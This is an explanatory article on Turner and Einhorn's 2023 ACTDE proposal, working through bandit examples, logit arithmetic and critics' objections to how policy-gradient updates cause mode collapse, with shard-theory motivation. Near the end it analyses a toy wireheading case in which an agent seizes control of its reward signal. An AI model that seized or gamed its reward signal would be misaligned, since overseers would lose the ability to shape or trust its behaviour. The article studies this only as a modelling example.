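# Action-conditioned TD error (ACTDE): Turner and Einhorn's 2023 proposal on mode collapse in reinforcement learning

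## The proposal, its terms and its motive in shard theory

Action-conditioned TD error (ACTDE) is a modified training signal for reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn high numerical rewards. Alex Turner and Michael Einhorn, who post as TurnTrout and MichaelEinhorn, proposed it on 19 June 2023 in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*. The post appeared on LessWrong, a forum widely read in AI safety, and on the Alignment Forum, its sister site for technical research. Turner came up with the equation, worked out the toy examples and wrote most of the text. Einhorn wrote the code and ran the experiments.

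Turner and Einhorn criticize policy-gradient methods, a family of algorithms that developers use, among other things, to train chatbots on human ratings. According to Turner, these methods let one kind of rewarded event update a network without limit, until a single output has replaced the others. ACTDE changes one term of the update so that a given reward moves the model a fixed distance from its starting point and no further. Turner and Einhorn claimed this only for "certain settings", and they called their results outside the simplest case mixed.

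### The terms, on one example

Suppose a language model has to continue the words "We had a" with either "wedding", which earns a reward of 1, or "party", which earns 0.5. The text so far is the state and the next word is the action. A problem with one state, several actions and an immediate reward is called a bandit, the simplest problem in reinforcement learning. The policy is the rule that gives each action a probability in a given state. A language model's policy gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word.

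The network computes a raw score for each action, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities by raising e to each one and dividing by the total. Two equal logits give 50% each. If the logit for "wedding" is higher by 1, its probability is e/(e + 1), or 73%. A lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 5 gives 99.3%. The probabilities depend only on the gap between the logits, and no finite gap gives 100%, so the gap must grow without limit as the policy approaches certainty.

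The argument uses two kinds of value. *Generalized Policy Updates for Policy Optimization* (2019) defines the state value v(s) in the usual way, as the expected sum of discounted rewards when the policy chooses the actions from state s onwards. ("Discounted" means that each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ, at most 1.) The action value q(s,a) is the same expected sum when the first action is a and the policy chooses the rest. In the bandit nothing comes after the first word, so q is the reward, which is 1 for "wedding" and 0.5 for "party" whatever the policy. The state value is the average of those two numbers, weighted by the policy's probabilities, so it changes when the policy changes.

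The advantage of an action is q(s,a) − v(s), how much better the action is than what the policy gets on average:

| Policy (wedding / party) | v(s) | Advantage of "wedding" | Advantage of "party" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0.75 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| 90% / 10% | 0.95 | +0.05 | −0.45 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.995 | +0.005 | −0.495 |

Policy-gradient methods make actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely. The quantity subtracted to compute the advantage, here v(s), is called the baseline. Without it, the probability of "party" would rise every time the model sampled it, because its reward of 0.5 is positive.

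In practice the algorithm does not know the true v(s). It learns an estimate, and after each action it compares that estimate with what happened. The result is the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

TD error = r + γ·v(s′) − v(s)

Here r is the reward and s′ is the next state. In the bandit, the middle term is zero. If the value estimate is correct, at 0.75, writing "wedding" gives a TD error of 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, the same as the advantage. A wrong estimate gives the update the wrong weight, and Turner's diagnosis begins with an estimate that keeps changing. ACTDE changes only the baseline, replacing v(s) with q(s,a).

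Turner and Einhorn chiefly have in mind proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method that limits the size of each policy update but not the number of updates. *ReLU to the Rescue* (2023) classifies PPO as an on-policy method, meaning one that learns from the policy's own recent actions, and notes that such methods typically encourage exploration by rewarding entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability across actions.

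Training on human ratings usually adds another restraint, the KL penalty. It penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference policy, normally the model as it was before this training. The distance is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(new probability / old probability) under the new policy. Going from 50/50 to 90/10 gives a divergence of 0.9·ln(1.8) + 0.1·ln(0.2), about 0.37, and going to complete certainty gives ln 2, about 0.69. The penalty rises ever more steeply as the policy approaches certainty, so a policy trained against it stops short of certainty.

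### Mode collapse as people discussed it in 2022

Mode collapse occurs when a policy concentrates its probability on one or a few outputs even though others are acceptable. The term comes from image generation. The pseudonymous researcher janus, then at the AI company Conjecture, did much to popularize its use for language models with *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022). The post compared OpenAI's davinci, a base model trained only to predict text, with text-davinci-002, which was trained further to follow instructions.

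text-davinci-002 gave almost the same reply every time it was asked "Are bugs real?", saying that the question has no single answer, and it often put more than 99% of its probability on one next token. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. janus also tried raising the temperature, which divides all the logits by a larger constant and so flattens the distribution. The replies changed little at 1.4 and became incoherent at 1.9. When janus rewrote a sentence in the middle of a reply, the continuation tended to return to the old ending, once word for word. janus concluded that the effect of the extra training was more complex than lowering the temperature.

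The same post contains the story that presumably gave Turner his example. Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, told janus that a team there had accidentally trained a GPT model too hard against a reward model for positive sentiment. Whatever the prompt, the completion ended up at a wedding party, though Christiano said the team had tried only prompts from a fiction dataset. Usually the story got there by plausible steps, but at least once the model wrote a section break and started an unrelated story about a wedding. The account is second-hand, and janus introduces it as "something like this". Such a collapse could happen if the reward model gave weddings a higher score than other happy events, because a wedding would then be the highest-scoring ending for any story.

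janus at first blamed text-davinci-002's behaviour on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare outputs, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and an algorithm such as PPO trains the language model to score well. The original title even ended in "due to RLHF". Within two weeks janus's *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) withdrew this. OpenAI had used the same human feedback data but a different method. As a commenter there reported from OpenAI's own description, the method was supervised fine-tuning: the model learned to imitate human-written demonstrations and model outputs that raters had given 7 out of 7. Another commenter pointed out that if those outputs came from earlier RLHF models, text-davinci-002 might have copied a collapse that RLHF had caused. Nobody in the thread knew whether they did.

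OpenAI did train the next model, text-davinci-003, with PPO, which allowed a more direct check. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), also from Conjecture, found that the preference for 97 did not recur in that model. Across four prompts for random numbers, the post found no consistent ranking of the base, fine-tuned and RLHF models by entropy. It also retested a story that janus had found uncanny, in which a lawyer hired to represent a chatbot kept walking out early. The old davinci model, which had no instruction training, had the lawyer leave in six of ten attempts. The post's explanation was that RLHF, unlike ordinary fine-tuning, normally includes a KL penalty, which keeps the model's entropy near that of the base model.

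That evidence has limits, some of which the post acknowledges. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published just afterwards, showed worse calibration and lower entropy after RLHF. One commenter objected that text-davinci-003's writing was clearly the less varied, since it would almost never produce a poem that didn't rhyme, and that entropy per token might be the wrong measure. Per-token entropy can miss this kind of narrowness because a model can have many options for each word and still end every story the same way.

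Turner drafted his analysis in the autumn of 2022, when he too thought RLHF was responsible for mode collapse in language models. In a footnote to the published post, he reports that empirical evidence had since made him think RLHF was less responsible, though he still considered the theory correct under its assumptions and worth testing. The proposal had therefore lost its most prominent example before publication. Imitation of highly rated text does not use an advantage, so a collapse caused by imitation is not evidence against the advantage equation. The wedding-party model may well be such evidence, but it is one anecdote, and a badly overtrained model might have collapsed in the same way under another update rule.

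### Why Turner wanted a finite update

Turner counts a policy that always writes "wedding" as a failure, although by the usual standard it is a success because it always produces the word with the higher reward. His reasoning depends on shard theory, an account of how values form that he developed with Quintin Pope.

*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner was then a postdoc, gives the example of seeing a friend smile. The smile triggers a reward in the brain, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or telling a joke. This leaves an influence on later decisions that becomes active in similar contexts, which Pope and Turner call a shard. *Shard Theory* (2022), an overview from a research group working on the idea, applies it to artificial networks. In this account, reinforcement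 makes some computations more likely to persist, these join into larger circuits that steer behaviour, and a mature agent acts on something like a negotiated compromise among them.

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner imagines a person who presses a reward button whenever an AI puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever the network was computing at the time, such as recognising trash or reaching for it, but need not make the AI want the button pressed again. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", and argues that the size of a reward should not be read as a measure of how good an outcome is. *How can reward be unnecessary as a ground-truth signal about alignment?* gives the example of someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs by rewarding it for lifting its front paws slightly. The reward builds towards standing, but the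 trainer does not value slightly lifted paws, and the training would have failed if the dog learned to hold its paws an inch off the ground forever.

On this view, when the model completes "We had a" with "wedding", the reward of 1 is an instruction to strengthen whatever produced "wedding" by some amount, but it is no reason to keep strengthening it without end. Turner writes, "We want a single situation to provide a finite amount of updating."

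A commenter under the post objected that once we know with confidence what is best, a policy should choose it nearly always. Given a choice between ice cream and a slap in the face, the commenter wrote, one would regret for eternity a policy that kept some probability on the slap. Turner replied that he does not treat reward as a sign of what is best, and that an AI can learn to reason correctly without infinite reinforcement of one line of reasoning. The commenter is right if the trained policy's only task is to pick between those two actions forever. But Turner is thinking of a network that will use its circuits in situations the reward never covered, where a lopsided network could be worse than an occasional poor choice in training.

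The premise about reward is disputed. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection from the writer gwern that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimise for reward. Turner later added a note restricting his essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which learn without a model of the environment. PPO is one of these methods, so the narrower claim is enough for ACTDE.

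Turner and Einhorn put their hopes for the method under the heading "Speculation", after warning that it might not work well for RLHF at scale. One hope is that a badly specified reward would do less damage. If the reward model wrongly gives a very high score to the string "I went to the barn", ACTDE's estimate of q soon predicts that score, the error falls to zero, and the string gets no further reinforcement. But if the reward model gives high scores to barns in general, the network can keep producing new barn sentences whose scores q does not yet predict, and each is reinforced. Christiano's model looks more like this harder case, since it reached its weddings through many different stories. How far ACTDE would have restrained it depends on how quickly q generalises from one wedding to the next.

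Turner and Einhorn also hoped to rely less on the KL penalty. In the bandit, ACTDE adds a fixed amount to the model's initial logits, so the final logits still reflect the original preferences and there is less need for a penalty to keep the policy close to the initial model. Turner's comment on whether this holds in general is "probably not". A commenter objected that KL terms exist mainly to prevent large jumps during training, and that an entropy bonus addresses mode collapse directly. The objection is fair for methods that compare each step with the previous policy, but the penalty in RLHF measures distance from the initial model, so Turner's comparison makes sense there.

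The remaining hope is the most speculative, and it ties the equation to AI safety. With less mode collapse, the model's next-token distributions keep more entropy. That may mean a greater variety of shards, because training would less often prune away the circuits that encode motives. More shards would mean a better chance that some of them care about humans. The *Shard Theory* overview explains that even a few such shards would matter, because they could bargain on our behalf inside a more capable system, and a small share of its influence might still be very valuable. The overview also says that shard theory's attempt will probably not succeed. The weakest step in the argument is from varied tokens to varied motives, for which Turner and Einhorn offer no evidence. A model that varies its wording but always steers the story to a wedding has plenty of entropy, yet from its text it appears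 to have only one goal.

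## Why the ordinary update raises one action's score without limit

Turner's case against the ordinary update starts from the advantage as PPO uses it, which is the expected TD error:

A(s,a) = E[r + γ·v(s′)] − v(s)

In the bandit this is the reward minus v(s), so the result depends on how the algorithm estimates v(s).

### Four episodes of the bandit

In the worked example in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, the two logits and the value estimate v start at zero. After each episode, the algorithm adds the advantage to the logit of the word it chose, then moves v a fraction α of the way towards the reward. Turner sets α to 1, so v always equals the latest reward after an update.

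| Episode | Word | v before | Advantage | Logit gap after | P(wedding) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wedding | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 2 | party | 1 | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 | 1.5 | 82% |
| 3 | party | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 1.5 | 82% |
| 4 | wedding | 0.5 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 2 | 88% |

After the first episode, the advantage is the latest reward minus the previous one, so repeating a word changes nothing. Switching from "wedding" to "party" lowers the logit for "party" by 0.5, and switching back raises the logit for "wedding" by 0.5. Each round trip therefore widens the gap between the two logits by 1, and no step after the first episode narrows it.

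The round trips become rarer as the gap grows. At a gap of 5 the model writes "party" about once in 150 tries, and at a gap of 10 about once in 22,000. But any finite gap leaves "party" some probability, so another round trip eventually happens, and the gap has no upper limit. Turner attributes this to the value estimate v not staying at the value of "wedding". Each "party" lowers v to 0.5, so the reward for the next "wedding" exceeds v and produces another update, even though the model has already received that reward many times.

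### Whether the oscillation is to blame

Oliver Sourbut, the commenter who had raised the choice between ice cream and a slap in the face, thought this explanation was wrong. In *All of Oliver Sourbut's Comments + Replies*, he objected that the oscillation is a standard textbook point and is caused by the constant learning rate. He also argued that only the moving-average estimate oscillates, not the advantage as defined, and that an unstable value estimate is not what makes policies collapse. Turner replied that the advantage can oscillate because it is defined relative to a policy. He agreed that a constant learning rate is a problem, but pointed out that ACTDE converges even with one, and concluded that the oscillation did cause the collapse in his example.

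One way to test this is to remove the oscillation and see whether the collapse goes away. Suppose the algorithm always knows the exact v for its current policy. Write p for the probability of "party", so that v = 1 − 0.5p. "Wedding" then has an advantage of 0.5p and comes up with probability 1 − p. "Party" has an advantage of −0.5(1 − p) and comes up with probability p. Either way the gap z between the logits widens, and the expected change per step is

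(1 − p)·0.5p + p·0.5(1 − p) = 2 × 0.5 × p(1 − p) = p(1 − p)

This is positive for every p strictly between 0 and 1. To see how quickly z grows, substitute p = 1/(1 + e^z), which turns the right-hand side into 1/(e^z + 2 + e^−z). Ignoring random variation and treating the steps as continuous, the solution that starts from equal logits is

e^z + 2z − e^−z = t

where t is the number of steps. For large t the first term dominates, so z grows like ln t and p shrinks like 1/t.

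| Steps | Logit gap z | P(party) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 13% |
| 100 | 4.5 | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.10% |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |

So the policy collapses even with a perfect value estimate. The 1/t rate holds beyond this example. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* that softmax policies trained on exact gradients converge at that rate, and gave a matching lower bound.

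The oscillating estimate does not make the gap between the two scores grow faster on average. With α at 1, v equals the previous reward. The chance that a "party" follows a "wedding" is about p(1 − p), and so is the chance of the reverse. Each switch widens the gap by 0.5, which again gives an expected change of p(1 − p) per step. The rate is the same because it depends on the average estimate, which is right even though the estimate is wrong at almost every step.

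Turner is correct that every update after the first in his table comes from a swing in v. But his comparison with ACTDE does not show that the swings are necessary for collapse, because ACTDE both replaces a moving baseline with one that settles down and changes where the policy ends up. A cleaner comparison keeps v(s) and removes only the swings, and the policy still collapses.

A baseline that never changes can be even worse. If v stays at 0.75, the correct value for the initial policy, and Turner's rule still adds the whole advantage to the chosen logit, then choosing "wedding" raises its logit by 0.25 and choosing "party" lowers its logit by 0.25. The gap therefore grows by 0.25 per step whichever word the model picks. After 1,000 steps the gap is 250, compared with 6.9 when v is accurate.

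Turner suggests in a footnote that a fixed α below 1 would not stop the unlimited growth but that a decaying schedule "probably does". He is right about the fixed α, but a decaying schedule does not stop the growth if only the value estimate's learning rate decays. For example, a learning rate of 1/n at episode n makes v the plain average of all rewards so far. *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) gives the usual conditions for value estimates to settle, which are that the learning rates sum to infinity and their squares have a finite sum. The 1/n schedule meets both conditions. But if k of the first n episodes produced "party", the average is 1 − 0.5k/n, and the next "wedding" has an advantage of 0.5k/n. One early "party" is therefore enough to keep every later "wedding" slightly above average. The updates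 shrink like 1/n, but the sum of 1/n has no limit, so the logit for "wedding" grows without limit. With a single "party" in the first ten episodes and only "wedding" afterwards, that logit gains about 2.3 by episode 1,000 and 5.8 by episode 1,000,000.

Shrinking the policy's own step sizes does limit the gap if they shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. With step sizes of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the expected gap levels off at about 0.4, which gives "wedding" a probability of 60%. This in effect stops the training early. The final policy then depends on the schedule as much as on the rewards, whereas Turner wanted each reward to determine a definite amount of updating.

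The objective drives the growth in all these cases. The average reward is 1 − 0.5p, which is highest when p is exactly zero. No finite gap gets p to zero, so an algorithm that keeps improving the average reward has to keep widening the gap. The size of the difference in reward affects only the speed. If "party" earned 0.99 instead of 0.5, the difference would be fifty times smaller, and the policy would still get "party" down to 0.1%, but it would need about 50,000 steps.

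### Whether more exploration would help

Sourbut's own diagnosis was that Turner should blame exploration. A policy that updates greedily on whatever it has seen so far may settle before it has seen enough, and reinforcement learning has many techniques for preventing this, from bonuses for trying uncertain actions to entropy regularisation. He referred Turner to the GLIE conditions, short for "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration". Singh and colleagues introduced the name for learning policies with two properties:

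1. In every state that the learner visits infinitely often, it tries every action infinitely often.
2. In the limit, it picks the action with the highest estimated value, with probability 1.

They proved that SARSA(0), an algorithm that learns action values from its own behaviour, reaches an optimal policy under these conditions if it stores its values in a table and its learning rates decay suitably.

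The second condition is a problem for this reply to Turner, because a policy that is greedy in the limit writes "wedding" with a probability that approaches 1, which is what he calls mode collapse. The bandit with an exact v behaves as GLIE requires. Its probability of writing "party" falls like 1/t, and because the sum of 1/t is infinite, it never stops writing "party" entirely. The expected number of occurrences between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000 is about seven. One of the GLIE strategies that Singh and colleagues propose, choosing a random action with probability c/n on the nth visit to a state, reduces exploration at the same rate.

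More recent theory confirms that the ordinary algorithm keeps exploring forever and still collapses onto one action. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed that with a suitable constant step size, no action's probability falls faster than 1/t, so the algorithm samples every action infinitely often yet converges to the best one. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends the convergence to any constant learning rate. The proof assumes that no two actions have exactly the same average reward. For two actions with different average rewards and no baseline, the algorithm keeps sampling both while the probability of the better one tends to 1. Without a baseline there is no value estimate to oscillate, so this result counts against Turner's explanation as well as Sourbut's.

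Tomek Korbak had made this point in a separate discussion about KL penalties. He co-wrote *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), which argues that plain reward maximisation is a flawed objective for fine-tuning language models because it collapses the distribution of outputs. When a commenter suggested that heavier optimisation would bring in the trade-off between exploring and exploiting, Korbak agreed that poor exploration could make the collapse worse and that standard tricks could help with that part. But he did not think good exploration would solve it, since "the optimal policy itself is the problem". *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) also traces collapse to the expected-return objective.

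Korbak also conceded that collapse onto the best action is arguably what one wants from reinforcement learning when the model is a decision-maker acting in the world, though it is a defect if the model is supposed to represent a range of good texts. This is close to Turner and Sourbut's disagreement about whether a reward marks what is best or merely shapes the network's circuits, which calculations with logits will not resolve.

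Unlike Sourbut's other remedies, entropy regularisation prevents the collapse in the bandit, because the entropy bonus moves the optimum away from always choosing one action. Mei and colleagues showed in 2020 that, with exact gradients, the regularised algorithm converges to its softmax optimum exponentially fast. The extra exploration is useful during training, but the policy stays mixed at the end because the objective has changed.

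### What the baseline does change

That the swinging and the accurate estimates of v gave the same average growth follows from a general fact about policy gradients. The gradient method changes the policy's parameters by (r − b)·∇log π(a), where π(a) is the probability of the chosen action, ∇ is the derivative with respect to the parameters, and b is the baseline. If b does not depend on the action, its expected contribution is

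Σₐ π(a)·b·∇log π(a) = b·Σₐ ∇π(a)

= b·∇(Σₐ π(a)) = b·∇1 = 0

The first line uses ∇log π = ∇π/π, and the second uses the fact that probabilities sum to 1. The result holds even if the baseline is very inaccurate or changes sharply from step to step, as long as the algorithm sets it before sampling the action. It does not hold for ACTDE, because the baseline q(s,a) depends on the action and so cannot be moved outside the sum.

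Turner's toy rule simplifies this method. The full softmax update, as *Small steps no more* gives it, multiplies the change to the chosen logit by one minus that action's probability and moves the other logits in the opposite direction. In the two-word bandit, with a step size of 1, choosing "wedding" therefore widens the gap by 2p(1 − b), and choosing "party" changes it by −2(1 − p)(0.5 − b). When these changes are weighted by the two words' probabilities, b cancels and the average is again p(1 − p). Turner's rule has the same average only if the baseline is right on average, which is why fixing it at 0.75 did so much damage.

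A baseline can affect individual training runs even when it leaves the average update unchanged. Each update changes the policy, the policy chooses the next action, and that action determines the next update, so the effects of an unlucky start can compound. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) studied this nearly three years before Turner's post. Researchers had mostly valued baselines for reducing the noise in gradient estimates. The paper compared pairs of baselines that produce equally noisy estimates, one above and one below the value that minimises noise, and found that they lead to quite different behaviour.

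When the baseline is low, most rewards exceed it, so the algorithm makes whichever action it just took more likely. This is called committal behaviour. When the baseline is high, most rewards fall below it, so the algorithm shifts probability towards the actions it did not just take, and the policy stays spread out for longer.

Chung and colleagues' simplest demonstration has two actions with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1. The worse action's reward is 0 − (−1) = 1 above the baseline, so choosing it makes it more likely. In 100 runs of 200 steps each, 5%, 14% and 22% settled on the worse action at three increasing step sizes. These runs used the natural policy gradient, which divides each update by the probability of the chosen action. It therefore moves much faster than the ordinary gradient when an action is rare. They proved that with the ordinary gradient, this two-action policy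 eventually converges to the better action whatever the constant baseline, although in their experiments it could stay stuck near the worse one for a long time.

They saw the same pattern with three actions, with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, starting from a policy that chose the best action about 0.6% of the time. With the low baseline, some of the 15 plotted runs ended on the second-best action. All 15 reached the best action with the high baseline, and also with v(s) as the baseline, though slowly in that case. In a grid of four rooms with goals of different value, lower baselines again made the policy's entropy fall faster. At the lowest setting, the agent got stuck on a policy that never reached any goal within the time limit.

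Turner's bandit has a committal baseline for exactly one step, because v starts at zero, below both rewards. If the first word happens to be "party", its probability rises from 50% to 62%. The next update of v corrects this. But suppose the baseline stayed at zero and the algorithm went on adding the whole reward to the chosen logit. Each "party" would then raise its own logit by 0.5, and the probability of writing "party" every time, for ever, would be

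0.5 × 0.62 × 0.73 × 0.82 × 0.88 × … ≈ 0.13

So at least 13% of runs would collapse onto the word with the lower reward. This is an exploration failure of the kind Sourbut had in mind, and more exploration would fix it. Collapse onto "wedding" is different because it happens however many times the model has sampled both words.

Using the state value as a baseline works against this kind of lock-in. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows why for the natural policy gradient. Without a baseline, an action sampled t times in a row gains a logit proportional to t, and the probability of sampling any other action falls exponentially, so fast that the algorithm may never try another one. With the true v(s) as the baseline, the updates shrink as the policy approaches certainty, because v(s) approaches the dominant action's reward. The logit then grows only like log t,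 and the alternatives keep a probability of at least order 1/t, which is just enough for the algorithm to continue sampling them. This guarantees convergence to the best action, given a suitable learning rate, but convergence can be very slow. In one simulation with 20 actions and noisy rewards, the second-best action started with a probability of 88% and had an average reward of 0.95, against 0.97 for the best action. The policy took about eight million iterations to move away from the second-best action.

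Turner also objects that v(s) penalises exploration, and these results bear on that objection. Suppose "We had a party at Chuck-E-Cheese" would earn a reward of 2, but the model has not yet written it. Once v is close to 1, an ordinary "party" gets an advantage of −0.5, so the model becomes less likely to start the sentence that would lead to the higher reward. This can happen, but removing the baseline would not prevent it. "Party" would then gain 0.5 each time it came up, while "wedding" would gain 1 and come up far more often. With the full gradient, the average update would be exactly the same as with the baseline. In Chung and colleagues' experiments, the lower baselines were the ones that left policies stuck.

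## How ACTDE limits the update, and when it does not

ACTDE changes what the algorithm subtracts from the observed return:

ACTDE(s,a) = E[r + γ·v(s′)] − q(s,a)

The ordinary update compares the result with the average expected from the state, whereas ACTDE compares it with the prediction for the action the model took. Turner wanted the signal to resemble reward prediction error, the difference between received and expected reward. He reasoned that the prediction should account for the model having written "party", because that is already known when the reward arrives.

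In *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, Turner reran his four episodes with q starting at zero for both words and both learning rates set to 1:

| Episode | Word | q(word) before | Error | Logit gap after | P(wedding) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wedding | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 2 | party | 0 | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 3 | party | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 0.5 | 62% |
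| 4 | wedding | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0.5 | 62% |

(The post gives .63, but e/(e + e^0.5) is 0.622.) Further training after the second episode changes nothing. The first "party" also gains 0.5, whereas it lost 0.5 under the ordinary update. This is why Turner says ACTDE does not penalise exploration, but that depends on q's initial values. If q started at 1 for both words, the first "party" would lose 0.5, as it did under the ordinary update.

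### Where the limit comes from

Write η for the policy's learning rate and α for the learning rate of the critic, the part of the algorithm that predicts values. When the model picks action a and the error is δ, the logit of a rises by ηδ and q(a) rises by αδ. The same errors drive both, so the logit always moves η/α times as far as q does:

logit(a) − logit₀(a) = (η/α)·[q(a) − q₀(a)]

The subscript 0 marks starting values. In the bandit q(a) stops moving when it reaches the reward r(a), so the final policy is

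π(a) ∝ π₀(a)·exp[(η/α)·(r(a) − q₀(a))]

On the nth choice of an action, the error is (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹·(r − q₀), and the sum of these errors approaches (r − q₀)/α. This total does not depend on the order of the episodes, or on the number of repeats once q has settled. A commenter asked whether ACTDE was equivalent to an environment that gives less reward for each repeated wedding. In the bandit it is, because with q₀ = 0, a rule with no baseline makes the same updates if the reward is multiplied by 1 − α at each repeat.

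Turner and Einhorn's other example has a reward of 10 for pizza and 11 for cookies. PPO would end up choosing cookies almost every time, while ACTDE ends at 27% pizza and 73% cookies, because a difference of 1 in reward becomes a gap of 1 between the logits. But that split depends on the learning rates η and α being equal. With α at 0.1 and η still at 1, the gap is 10 and the model chooses cookies 99.995% of the time. How far a given reward can move the policy therefore depends on the learning rates, which a note in the post's appendix partly covers.

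In the example, the policy also almost always picks one food for a long time before it reaches its final split. If q starts at zero and the model tries pizza first, the logit for pizza rises by 10 and the probability of cookies falls to 1 in 22,000. If the model tries cookies first, the probability of pizza falls to 1 in 60,000. A run of a few thousand episodes would look like mode collapse, possibly onto the worse option. Turner wondered in the appendix whether raising all the rewards might cause "temporary mode collapse", and with these numbers it does. Starting q at 10 for both foods avoids the problem and leads to the same final policy.

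When rewards are random, the guarantee also requires the two learning rates to stay in proportion. With constant rates, q is a weighted average of its starting value and the rewards so far, so both q and the logit stay within fixed ranges. If α instead falls as 1/n while η stays at 1, q settles at the average reward, but each new reward still differs from that average by a random amount, and the logit changes by that full amount. If the rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the logit's standard deviation after 10,000 choices of the action is about 100. Turner considered convergence with a constant learning rate an advantage of ACTDE.

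### The same optimum as a KL penalty

Consider the usual alternative, which maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the initial policy:

Σₐ π(a)·r(a) − β·Σₐ π(a)·ln[π(a)/π₀(a)]

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another gains nothing, so r(a) − β·ln[π(a)/π₀(a)] is the same for every action. Solving for π gives π(a) ∝ π₀(a)·exp[r(a)/β], the closed form that *Why does Reverse KL encourage mode collapse in RL?* (2026) also uses. If q₀ is constant, this is ACTDE's final policy with β = α/η.

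In the wedding bandit with β = 1, for example, the 50/50 policy scores 0.75. Always writing "wedding" scores 0.307, a reward of 1 minus a penalty of 0.693. ACTDE's policy has the highest possible score, 0.781, which is its average reward of 0.811 minus a penalty of 0.030.

In the bandit, ACTDE can reduce the need for a KL penalty because it ends at the same policy the penalty would have produced. The two methods still behave differently if something disturbs that policy. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) uses the result that a KL penalty makes the objective strongly concave in the policy. There is then a single best policy, and the penalty pulls the model back towards it from anywhere. With ACTDE, if training on other prompts shifts the logits for "wedding" and "party" after q has become accurate, the errors stay at zero and the shift remains.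 One commenter made the related point that people prefer KL and entropy penalties because the optimal policy is easy to reason about.

Neither method guarantees a varied policy. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that a weak KL penalty can specify a collapsed target, and ACTDE's target also collapses when rewards differ widely. In Turner's example of wireheading, in which an agent seizes control of its reward signal, eating pizza earns 10, wireheading earns 100, and the policy starts at 1% pizza and 99% wireheading. The post gives the final policy as about .02% pizza and 99.98% wireheading. But a reward difference of 90 multiplies the odds in favor of wireheading by e^90, which gives about 10^39 to 1 from an even start and about 10^41 to 1 from Turner's. From an even start, .02% pizza would correspond to a difference of only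 8.5.

The logits are finite, as Turner says, but the policy is indistinguishable in practice from a collapsed one. After a single episode of wireheading with q at zero, the probability of pizza is about 4 × 10^−46, so the model would never try pizza again. The ordinary update might even change the policy less. With small steps and an accurate v, it widens the gap between the logits only logarithmically, and would need more than 10^36 steps to reach the same gap.

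### What the full gradient and a good critic do

The derivation relies on Turner's simplified rule, which changes only the chosen logit. Under the full softmax update, choosing one of the two words moves the gap in its favour by 2δ(1 − π), where π is that word's probability and η is 1. Take q₀ = 0 and α = 1 again and try each word once:

| Order | Gap after first word | Gap after second word | Final P(wedding) |
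|---|---|---|---|
| wedding, then party | 2 × 1 × 0.5 = 1 | 1 − 2 × 0.5 × 0.731 = 0.269 | 57% |
| party, then wedding | −2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.5 | −0.5 + 2 × 1 × 0.622 = 0.745 | 68% |

By then q is exact for both words, so the policy stays permanently at 57% or 68%, depending on chance. The update is still finite, because each word's errors add up to at most its reward divided by α, and the gap moves by at most twice that amount times η. But the final policy is no longer the initial policy plus the rewards, and no longer matches the KL optimum.

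ACTDE has a more serious problem when the critic is already accurate. By definition, q(s,a) is the expected value of r + γ·v(s′). If the critic has learned q exactly, the expected error is zero for every action under every policy, and on average the policy learns nothing. If developers took the sensible precaution of training the critic on samples from the initial model before updating the policy, the policy in the bandit would stay at 50/50. Turner and Einhorn list it as an advantage that the policy stops updating when q is self-consistent, and it is one if the policy has already learned from the rewards.

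A critic that is accurate about only some actions can reverse the policy's preference, because ACTDE reinforces each action by how much its reward exceeds the critic's estimate. If q starts at 0.9 for "wedding" and 0 for "party", then under Turner's rule "wedding" can gain only 0.1 while "party" gains 0.5. The model ends up writing "party" 60% of the time, even though "party" has the lower reward.

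### The term that ACTDE leaves out

Both problems with the critic come from using a baseline that depends on the action, which, unlike v(s), does not drop out of the average gradient. For ACTDE in the bandit, that gradient is

Σₐ π(a)·[r(a) − q(a)]·∇log π(a) = Σₐ r(a)·∇π(a) − Σₐ q(a)·∇π(a)

The first sum on the right is the gradient of expected reward. The second is the same gradient computed from the critic's predictions. As the predictions improve, the second cancels the first.

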